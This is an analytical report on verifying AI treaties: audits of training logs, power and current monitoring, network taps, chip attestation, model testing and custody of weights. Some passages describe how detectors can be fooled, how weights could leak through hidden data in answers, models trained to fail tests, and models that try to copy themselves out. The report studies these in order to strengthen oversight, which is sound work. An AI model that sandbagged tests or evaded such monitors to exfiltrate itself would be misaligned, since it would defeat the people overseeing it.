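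A clean audit shows that the paperwork is consistent, but a government that controls the provider can make false paperwork consistent too. Inspectors therefore need to check the log against something harder to forge.

### Re-running samples of declared work

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A detailed log consists of these checkpoints and the code and data used between them. Inspectors can choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, load the first, run the same code on the same data, and compare the result with the second. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this check.

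Suppose 1% of the logged segments are false and inspectors re-run 300. The probability that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The calculation is the same as for missing serial numbers, so the sample does not need to grow with the total. For a run of 100,000 segments, checking 300 repeats only 0.3% of the computation.

Re-running logged segments of training can't detect work on chips that kept no log. If an operator has 10,000 chips, logs the work of 9,000 honestly and trains a secret model on the other 1,000, every re-run segment will match its log.

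Even within the log, random sampling can miss a false segment. An operator might join two unrelated runs and present them as one, so that only the segment at the join is false. In a log of 100,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding that segment. Baker and colleagues suggest instead running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

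A match also does not prove that the training happened. Code that looks like a training program could overwrite the weights with values hidden in the data, and rerunning it would give the same result. Inspectors can make such forgeries harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and by testing whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data best. But nobody can set the order in advance when a model generates its own data during training.

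Honest repetitions can also differ slightly, because chips do not always produce identical results. Inspectors must therefore allow some mismatch, and a forger can try to stay within that allowance. Baker and colleagues report that the method has had only limited experimental tests. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three include re-running, and seven call for on-site inspectors.

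### Measuring power

Even chips that keep no log use electricity, which a trusted meter can record. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could not rule out. The meter records the total energy used by the declared work, any hidden work and overheads such as idle power. The same declared calculation can use different amounts of energy depending on the numbers involved, so an operator can run it with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

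They express the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity. Its upper limit is the smaller of two quantities:

h(r₁ − r₀)/c + b and (1 − h)g

Here h is the share of capacity the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation might use, and c is the lowest energy for a hidden one. The term b covers uncertainty about overheads, and g is how much faster the hidden work can run by using less precise numbers. As the declared work grows, the first quantity, the energy that hidden work could use undetected, increases, and the second, the machine time left for hidden work, decreases.

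On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, declared operations in 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. Hidden 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51 picojoules and ran twice as fast. This makes b about 0.26. When declared work takes up 42% of the machine, both quantities equal 1.16. In that worst case, the meter cannot rule out that the machine performed more hidden operations than it could have performed declared ones in the whole period.

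The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that every quantity takes the value most favorable to the cheat, and it treats hidden work as multiplication by zero, which would train nothing. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41. With further restrictions, including the right to re-run declared work under the conditions the meter observed, the bound falls to 0.059.

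If that last figure held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden capacity would equal 5,900 chips running at full speed. Those chips would need almost 200 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only two days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Power accounting this accurate could help enforce a high limit but would be of little use for a low one.

The pattern of power use over time reveals more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. He recorded the chip while it was idle and while it answered requests, and fitted a detector to only those permitted activities. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically three seconds after they started, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier classifiers had learned from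 examples of prohibited work. One, by Rahman and Tajdari, was 98% accurate in ordinary tests but detected only 43% of training that was disguised in a way it had not learned.

The reference recording is the weak point because an operator who secretly trains during it can make the detector fail without any sign. Inspectors would notice if they had left out a permitted activity, because the detector would raise constant alarms. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. A test with ordinary, undisguised training did not expose the problem.

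Kimpson tested a single chip and a small model, against operators who did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine readings or ignore brief anomalies.

### Network traffic and limits on links

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy a sample of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links are proprietary and carry data so fast that manufacturers would have to redesign them. Links between servers are easier to tap but would reveal less, and even there, at about 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Confirming from the samples that a cluster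 ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. A device computes a hash of everything that passes through them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors keep the hashes, so the operator cannot rewrite the record afterwards. The inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure computer, which checks it against the declared work without showing the inspectors the contents.

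A secret run could still take place inside the building. The device is meant to stop the run's results from leaving over the network, so it removes messages that an operator might hide in the timing or formatting of traffic. Guards would have to prevent anyone from carrying a drive out. The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

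Inspectors could cap the traffic instead of reading it. In training, chips share gradients, which are adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes, while a written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to anything else. Sending a full set of gradients over a link of one gigabyte a second takes more than three minutes, and training normally repeats this exchange many times.

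Scher and Thiergart think that this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. But Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative, and points out that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, over ordinary internet connections, using methods that need less communication. Small groups of chips can also pose a risk. At full speed, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days without sending any data outside the group.

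### Attestation by the chip

A chip could also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of what it is running. The chip starts only with approved system software, a feature called secure boot. That software records which code, data and weights the operator loads, and signs a certificate with the chip's secret key. To reveal whether an operator has deleted any certificates, the chip could keep a running count of them in storage that the operator cannot alter.

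A valid certificate would prove that a particular program ran on a particular chip with particular inputs. No outside measurement is as precise, but the certificate can be trusted only if the hardware is secure, and the operator owns that hardware and another country may have designed it. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Engineers usually cannot fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

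According to Ansari, the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips in April 2026, while a frontier training run uses thousands. H100s have counters that record their operations, but these were designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it.

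### Computers that both sides trust

Re-running a segment requires loading the developer's weights, code and data, which are the secrets it most wants to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

One way to approach that ideal is a small data centre under divided control, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the results. The operator controls what leaves the building by blocking radio signals, supervising the staff and searching them on the way out, and releasing only an agreed answer such as "pass" or "fail". Three hundred such answers contain at most 300 bits, or 38 bytes, which is far too little to leak the 200 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example.

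The IAEA makes a similar concession when it lets a state draw an accounting area around a secret process step and checks only what goes in and out. Checking a training run is harder because the operator must bring the secrets themselves into the room where the checking happens. Inspectors may also need the same type of chips as the operator to reproduce its results, and those chips could contain hidden functions.

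Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. Trusted clusters are still only planned, and Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing would be very difficult to achieve. The closest working precedent is a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using the protected mode of ordinary chips to run confidential safety tests.

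### Six layers

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods in layers, each of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. Three of the layers are technical, and the table gives the role of each.

| Question | Features on the chip | Network taps | Power and other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared run take place? | Signed certificates | Traffic matches the declaration | Re-running samples |
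| Did it obey the rules? | Tests in the chip's protected mode | Tests on a trusted cluster | Tests on a trusted cluster |
| Did known chips do anything else? | Certificates account for all chip time | No unexplained traffic | Measured activity fits the declared work |
| Are there hidden chips? | Chips that refuse prohibited work | Servers that refuse prohibited work | Tracking from the factory |

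The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, and each applies to every row. A cheat needs only one question on which every layer provides weak evidence, so strong evidence on the other three questions does not help.

Re-running the declared work will not expose the operator's 1,000 unlogged chips, but the operator must still explain the power they use. The operator could hide that power use by making the declared work use less power, but re-running that work under the observed conditions limits how much can be hidden this way. The technicians who set up the secret run also know about it, and some may disclose it.

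The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. Three independent layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss one in eight. But network taps and power sensors both rely on trusted clusters and on the same guards and enclosures. If these were two of the three layers and one compromised cluster disabled both, the remaining layer would miss half of all violations.

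The human layers are available now, since they need no new equipment. Large projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a state can confine a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and automation is reducing the number of people AI development needs. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting access, for example by letting inspectors into data centres.

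### What a compute threshold misses

Inspectors who could measure every run exactly would still be checking a proxy. Ansari lists several ways to gain capability without crossing a limit on training computation, which he takes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP followed by another of 2 × 10²⁴ exceeds 10²⁵ in total, but a rule that counts each run separately would miss it.
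- Reuse, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or enlarges a model after its first training.
- More computation at inference. A system that generates 100 answers and selects the best uses 100 times as much computation per question, while the training total stays the same.

Developers can also split a run among sites or cloud providers, so that no single record shows its size.

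The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely linked to its danger, and the link weakens as computing requirements fall. The kind of training data also matters. A 2023 American executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

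Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to mark which runs deserve scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model above 10²⁵ has high-impact capabilities. Its developer must assess the risks and report serious incidents, but may go on training. Baker and colleagues similarly see verification as a way to monitor AI development near the frontier, so that governments understand new capabilities before they spread.

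This is a good defence of a reporting rule, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line only has to file some paperwork. It is a weaker defence of a ban such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, where crossing the line is the violation. It also does not help with a dangerous model that stays below the line, since nobody examines it. Governments could ask for reports on large fine-tuning runs and on heavy use of a model after training, but they would have to monitor many more activities.

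### Testing the finished model

Inspectors could test what the model can do instead of measuring how much computation produced it. Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements: the inspectors must test the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the tests must work.

To confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested, inspectors can compare hashes of the two sets of weights. They also need to check the surrounding code, because an operator could write a program that sends sensitive questions to a safer model. Protected chips or a trusted cluster could hide the weights from the inspectors and the test questions from the operator.

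The last requirement is the hardest. If a model completes a dangerous task, the inspectors know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the developer may have trained it to fail. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, as in most inspections. A model that fails on one attempt may also succeed within a thousand, or after a week of fine-tuning, so testers would have to try both. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of such tests was at an early stage, and that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved.

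Testing a finished model also can detect a dangerous capability only after it exists. Inspectors with access to the training log could test checkpoints during the run and ask the operator to stop, but only for declared runs. A matching hash shows that the inspectors tested the declared file, but not how many copies exist or what someone has since trained a copy to do.

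## Model weights: files that can be copied

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can skip the training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a copied model, someone would need only its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power. RAND cites an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

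A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is a file of one terabyte (1 TB, or 10¹² bytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so 13 of these chips can hold the file, and two standard eight-chip servers can run the model. The training run in the earlier example needed 33,000 chips for 100 days. Oversight under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at clusters of more than 16 H100s, so the two servers would fall just outside it.

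### Why counting copies fails

Inspectors can notice stolen plutonium because the plant has less of it afterward, and a stolen chip because its slot in the rack is empty. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place with the same hash, so inspectors who find every declared copy where it should be can't tell from that whether anyone has stolen the weights.

Inspectors also have no reliable total to start from. Developers keep checkpoints and backups, and run working copies on the servers that handle user requests. Someone could also have made another copy at any time before the agreement began. Destruction is hard to verify for the same reason. Inspectors can watch a state cut up a missile and subtract one from its declared stock. They can watch an operator wipe a disk, but they cannot show that no other disk holds the file. If an agreement required a state to give up a model, the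 other parties would have to trust that it had kept no copy.

RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The public record since then appears to contain no confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief could copy the weights without removing the original and keep the copy private.

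### Checking custody

Inspectors would therefore have to check custody: who can reach the weights, how much data leaves the building, and how well the developer protects both. Outgoing data is the easiest of these to express as a number. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, the 1 TB file leaves in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. If a device on the line limits outgoing data to 10 GB a day, the same file takes 100 days. The limit does not make copying impossible, but it gives inspectors who review the traffic every week about 14 chances to notice before the copy is complete.

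The limit also applies to ordinary use. If a written answer takes up five kilobytes, 10 GB a day allows two million answers. That is plenty for a company's own researchers but far too few for a public service with hundreds of millions of users. RAND interviewed 32 experts and found a heated debate about output limits. Some thought the limits were an extremely useful safeguard that did little harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The two sides may have had different uses in mind.

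The limit also protects smaller models less. A model a tenth as large could be copied out in ten days under the same limit, although its answers would be just as long. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise developers need other controls. Their draft would keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single facility, with a limit built into the hardware. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft is mainly meant for a developer whose models do research inside the company, where a tight limit would be less disruptive than in a public service.

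They also warn that the limit might make training across several sites infeasible. This is a drawback for developers but would help inspectors, because a limit that kept weights in would also stop a site from secretly joining most kinds of distributed training. At 10 GB a day, the 200 GB exchange of gradients in the earlier example would take 20 days.

### Security levels

RAND's report grades protection by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

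| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Untargeted or low-priority attacks | Weights stored only on servers, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
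| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Many of these measures are easy to inspect. Inspectors could compare the list of people with access against the logs and confirm that the output limit is in place. They would still need an agreed standard, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought developers would have to cut the number of people with access to the low tens to secure weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

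RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 and withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and a budget of up to $1 billion. In *Security*, a talk given after RAND's report, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though she stressed that no public figures exist. If she was right, an inspection then could have confirmed that a developer met its declared level, but that level would not have kept out a foreign intelligence service.

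The security levels are also designed for an owner who wants to keep the weights from leaving, but under a treaty, the owner may want a secret copy. A state could run a perfect SL5 facility and still keep a second copy elsewhere. Nuclear plants have guards against thieves and also IAEA safeguards to detect diversion by the state. For weights, inspectors would similarly need to supply or seal the device that limits outgoing data, and to watch the doors. Even then, a clean record would show only that no large file had left by the monitored routes since monitoring began.

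The disclosure problem is unusually severe for model weights. An inspector who examines the defences around the weights learns the weak points in the defences, and a rival with that knowledge could take the whole model in one successful theft. Plutonium is harder to steal, even for someone who knows the layout of the reprocessing plant. Inspectors could reduce the risk by receiving only a daily total of the data that left the site, which reveals little about the model or its defences, but they would be less certain about everything else.

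### Which model a server runs

Custody also lets inspectors monitor how people use a model. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can monitor a deployed model fully only if they know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors would still need to know that its servers run the declared model. Chips could attest to this if both sides trusted the hardware.

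Inspectors could also repeat some of the computation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server that checks a random sample of the logged answers. An answer that the declared model would not have produced might come from a different model or contain hidden data. The scheme works only if the operator cannot predict which answers the server will check. The server must not leak the weights either, which is easier to ensure because it only has to send out a verdict.

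A monitor that runs for years must not constantly raise false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that inspectors can check after each of a model's answers, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a limit chosen in advance. In trials on four models, it quickly caught the less informed attackers. Its success against better-informed attackers varied, and some who leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 answers.

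At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 1 TB file would take about 270 trillion tokens. That is more than 700 years of output for a service producing a billion tokens a day, but only about nine months for one producing a trillion, so the largest services would still need other safeguards. Small secrets, such as an encryption key, could leak much sooner.

### Published weights

Some developers publish their weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" because users run the models on their own hardware and can remove the safeguards. RAND's security levels don't cover published models, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

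Publication of model weights is easy to detect because it happens in public, but nobody can reverse it. An agreement could require tests before release, and inspectors could confirm that the tests were done, but they could not guard the weights afterward.

Many companies oppose a ban. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. For example, after OpenAI's agents recently broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

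Checking custody of a closed model's weights has little value once a published model can do the same things, so the gap between open and closed models determines how long the checks are worthwhile. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says that Kimi K3, its most powerful open model, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The developer's claims suggest that the gap differs from task to task, so an agreement could not rely on a single estimate of it.

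### Models that imitate other models

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and legal, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). Anthropic then similarly accused at least seven Chinese developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba between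 May and July, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

Both reports come from interested parties, and Anthropic's totals depend on its own judgement of who was behind the user accounts. But even if the figures are correct, a custody check would have found nothing wrong, because the weights never moved. At five kilobytes each, 151 million exchanges over three months come to about 8 GB a day, which would fit within the 10 GB limit in the example above.

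Inspectors could count exchanges in the developer's records and look for another model's answers in a training log. Neither check would show whether a customer was using the answers to build a competing model or for ordinary work. The general purpose criterion in biology raises the same difficulty. Governments also disagree about which uses are acceptable. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments.

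Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made 10,750 training examples from about 5,000 selected answers by OpenAI's o1. The effect on the wider competition is uncertain. An American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering and better algorithms. Reuters also reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A developer therefore loses less when its model is imitated than when its weights are stolen, but inspectors are much less likely to be able to prove imitation.

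### Altered copies

After brief further training, a copied model has nearly the same abilities but a completely different hash. Inspectors who relied on hashes would class it as a new model.

Inspectors could compare the two models' weights. Models trained separately from different random starting points do not end up with the same weights, so a close match across billions of numbers would be strong evidence that one model came from the other. But inspectors would need both files on a cluster that both owners trusted, and further training makes a copy's weights differ more from the original's. There is no clear point at which an altered copy becomes a new model.

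An agreement could set the boundary by rule. For example, it could require developers to declare which model each new one started from, and apply a model's restrictions to every model derived from it. The check on training logs described earlier, which requires random starting weights, would help expose a developer who claimed to have trained an altered copy from scratch. It would not help with undeclared copies.

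### Pathogens and weapon designs

A pathogen sample resembles model weights in that one copy is enough to make more, and a full freezer does not prove that nobody took any. But someone has to carry the sample, keep it alive and know how to grow it, and the organism may change as it multiplies. A file can cross a border in minutes and arrive identical. An escaped pathogen can also spread from person to person on its own, whereas a model needs a computer to run on. Future models may reduce this last difference, since Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to copy themselves out among the threats developers should prepare for.

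Weights are easier to police than pathogens in one respect, because a model exists only if someone trained it, while a trace of anthrax bacteria may have a natural source. If inspectors found the weights of a restricted model on an undeclared server, the owner would have to explain them, as the operator of an enrichment plant has to explain a particle of highly enriched uranium.

A nuclear weapon design is also information, and secrecy protected it poorly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Toby Ord, documents how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, and argues that equally strict security would not keep the key ideas of AI development from leaking. An output limit can stop weights from leaking because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, but it can't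 contain a training method that people can remember. A later RAND report similarly notes that developers can centralise weights on secured servers, but their algorithmic insights also exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

Model weights differ from a weapon design most seriously in what the holder still needs. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build the weapon. Weights are a finished product, and the 16 chips that could run the 1 TB model are ordinary commercial goods.

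### What chips still control

Hatz notes a warning by Sastry and colleagues that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. How much a release undermines those controls depends on what the new holder wants to do with the model.

Suppose the 16 chips in the two servers generate 4,000 tokens a second in total, and an AI agent working without a break uses 40 tokens a second. The servers could then run 100 agents at once. At one kilowatt per chip, larger numbers of agents would need the following.

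| Agents at once | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 16 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 160,000 | 160 MW |

To run a million AI agents as researchers, a state would need more chips than the training run in the earlier example, and satellites could probably find the site. Ten thousand agents would need well under 10 MW, the level below which satellites can't reliably detect a site. Inspectors might still notice the missing chips if they had tracked them from the factory. These rates are only illustrative, and better chips and more efficient models would reduce the hardware needed for the same work.

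Chips also limit what the holder of a stolen model can do next. To keep up with the leaders, the holder must steal the next generation or train it. Training it would still take thousands of chips, though fewer each year. Distillation would reduce that number, but the holder would still need chips.

Hardware controls do almost nothing against a small group that wants answers to a few dangerous questions. A weapon recipe might take a few thousand tokens, which the two servers could produce in a second or two, and the group could rent the servers for an hour instead of buying them. A copied file lacks the features that Ansari thinks make computing power easier to regulate, so inspectors who want to keep a model from such a group have to act before the file leaves the building or the developer publishes it.

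## Whether AI is closer to nuclear technology or to biology

Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count fuel assemblies, but they cannot count the copies of a model's weights, just as they cannot count the bacteria in a flask. All three AI objects are closer to biology than to uranium in how widely people use them. The table compares the five objects on the physical questions and on distinguishability and integration. An asterisk marks a disputed score.

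| | Fissile material | Biology | AI chips | Training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | No | Yes, for now | Only the largest | No |
| Countable | Yes, with measurement error | Equipment only | Yes, exactly | From the operator's logs | No |
| Gives off a signal | At close range | No | Only in large clusters | Power use, network traffic | No |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes | Few developers at the frontier | Only until they leak |
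| Hard to copy | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, since imitation is cheaper | No |
| Stays relevant | Yes | Lists need revising | Less each year* | Less each year* | Until a published model catches up |
| Distinguishability | Low | Low | Low | Low for purpose, higher for size* | Low |
| Integration | Low | Low military, high civilian* | High* | High | High |

The grades for nuclear technology and biotechnology in the last two rows come from Vaynman and Volpe. They also graded semiconductors, but only in an appendix, as an example of what they left out of their data. That grade covers all chips, including those in cars and telephones. AI chips have broad uses too, but they are in far fewer places, mostly the data centres of a few companies. The scores for relevance are disputed because estimates vary widely of how fast developers learn to get the same result from less computation.

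### Why states opened their nuclear plants

Vaynman and Volpe's study covers weapons and weapon platforms that states have used since the industrial revolution. To check for gaps, they compared their list with the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They defined each technology, traced its history and looked for points where its character changed. Then they graded its attributes, judged which mattered most, and recorded what states had tried to agree on and how well the outcome fitted the theory.

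Nuclear technology scores low on both measures. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the civilian and military routes separate only when someone starts to build the weapon. In 1963 an American intelligence estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The technology also has few uses. It makes electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, and that list has not grown in seven decades. The plants are expensive and stand apart from other industry, so an inspector can see all of a plant and learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

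West Germany is their main example. In 1967, during the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, officials in Bonn worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets. They did not mention any danger to the rest of West Germany's forces or industry. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by letting it confirm that Bonn was not secretly building a bomb.

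The evidence for Bonn's worries is a US State Department memorandum on why West Germany opposed the treaty. The memorandum doesn't mention wider risks, but that is only weak evidence that nobody in Bonn saw any. According to Baker, the nuclear powers also eased fears of commercial disadvantage by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection. The IAEA also built a good record of keeping secrets, and in 1998 it said that no government had ever complained of a leak of safeguards information.

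Low integration does not protect the nuclear plants themselves, as Iran's complaints about inspections show.

### Biotechnology and the chemical industry

Vaynman and Volpe split biotechnology into periods before and after 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. Military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart in both periods, but civilian uses multiplied in the second, especially once researchers learned to recombine DNA in 1973. By 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs, but biological weapons stayed with a few special military units. The integration grade since 1953 is therefore mixed, low for the military and high for the civilian economy.

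Chemical technology has the same mixed grade, yet states accepted intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to differences between the chemical and biotechnology industries. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was mature and heavily regulated, and inspectors could learn few secrets useful to competitors. Biotechnology companies fought inspections hard because they had recent discoveries to protect.

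This is plausible, but it weakens biology as a test of the theory. To decide whether military or civilian integration counted for more, Vaynman and Volpe looked at the arguments between governments and industry over the treaties, which are part of the outcome the grades were meant to explain. They group chemistry with nuclear technology, and they put biology in the "dead zone", where they expect agreements to fail. They rate biology as only moderate support for the theory because states did sign a convention, though without inspections.

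For AI, the comparison with chemistry matters as much as the one with biology. It suggests that wide civilian use is an obstacle to verification mainly while an industry's secrets are fresh and valuable, as those of leading AI developers are.

### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reasons that talks on anti-satellite weapons did. Any sign that a system is military would be deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Since AI will spread through both armed forces and the economy, states will refuse that access for fear of what else it would reveal.

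On this reasoning, AI is a harder case than biology because it is also spreading through armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies, and an American military programme that uses AI to sort and analyse information for commanders. The most similar technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's data are drones and satellites, which score high on both kinds of integration.

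The forecast rests on few cases. Only five fall in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty. Another is motor vehicles, mainly pickup trucks that fighters mount guns on. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of an agreement on these vehicles as strong support for their theory. Yet they left semiconductors out of the data because states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of an agreement would be weak evidence. The same is probably true of trucks. Without trucks, the only failures left are satellites, drones and cyber weapons.

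The study does not count components as part of an AI weapon, so it also never tested chips, the starting point of most AI proposals. But its definition of nuclear technology includes the capacity to make plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the main input to a nuclear weapon. If the NPT had tried to control only finished bombs, nuclear technology might look much less promising.

The appendix describes one attempt to inspect general-purpose machines. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany, which had some 7,000 factories, many of them able to make both military and commercial goods. Allied inspectors had to distinguish machine tools for general use from those for war, but many served both purposes. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors left much of the machinery in place, so they had to keep returning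 without warning to check that nobody had converted it. AI chips pose a similar problem, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse the visits.

The forecast also concerns military applications, whereas most proposals for verifying AI agreements would limit the size of training runs. The NPT allows a state to enrich uranium for power stations but not for bombs, so inspectors have to judge purpose. A training run above a size limit would break the rule whether a hospital or an army ordered it. Inspectors would have to measure the run but not judge its purpose, which would remove much of the detection problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The disclosure problem would remain, and may get worse, because a limit on everyone would also cover the clusters that armed forces use.

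Negotiators can sometimes create a difference that inspectors can measure. Hatz cites Hickey, who draws this lesson for AI from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but was allowed. A training run has no such built-in signature, though researchers are trying to find one using power and network measurements.

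### Baker's qualified optimism

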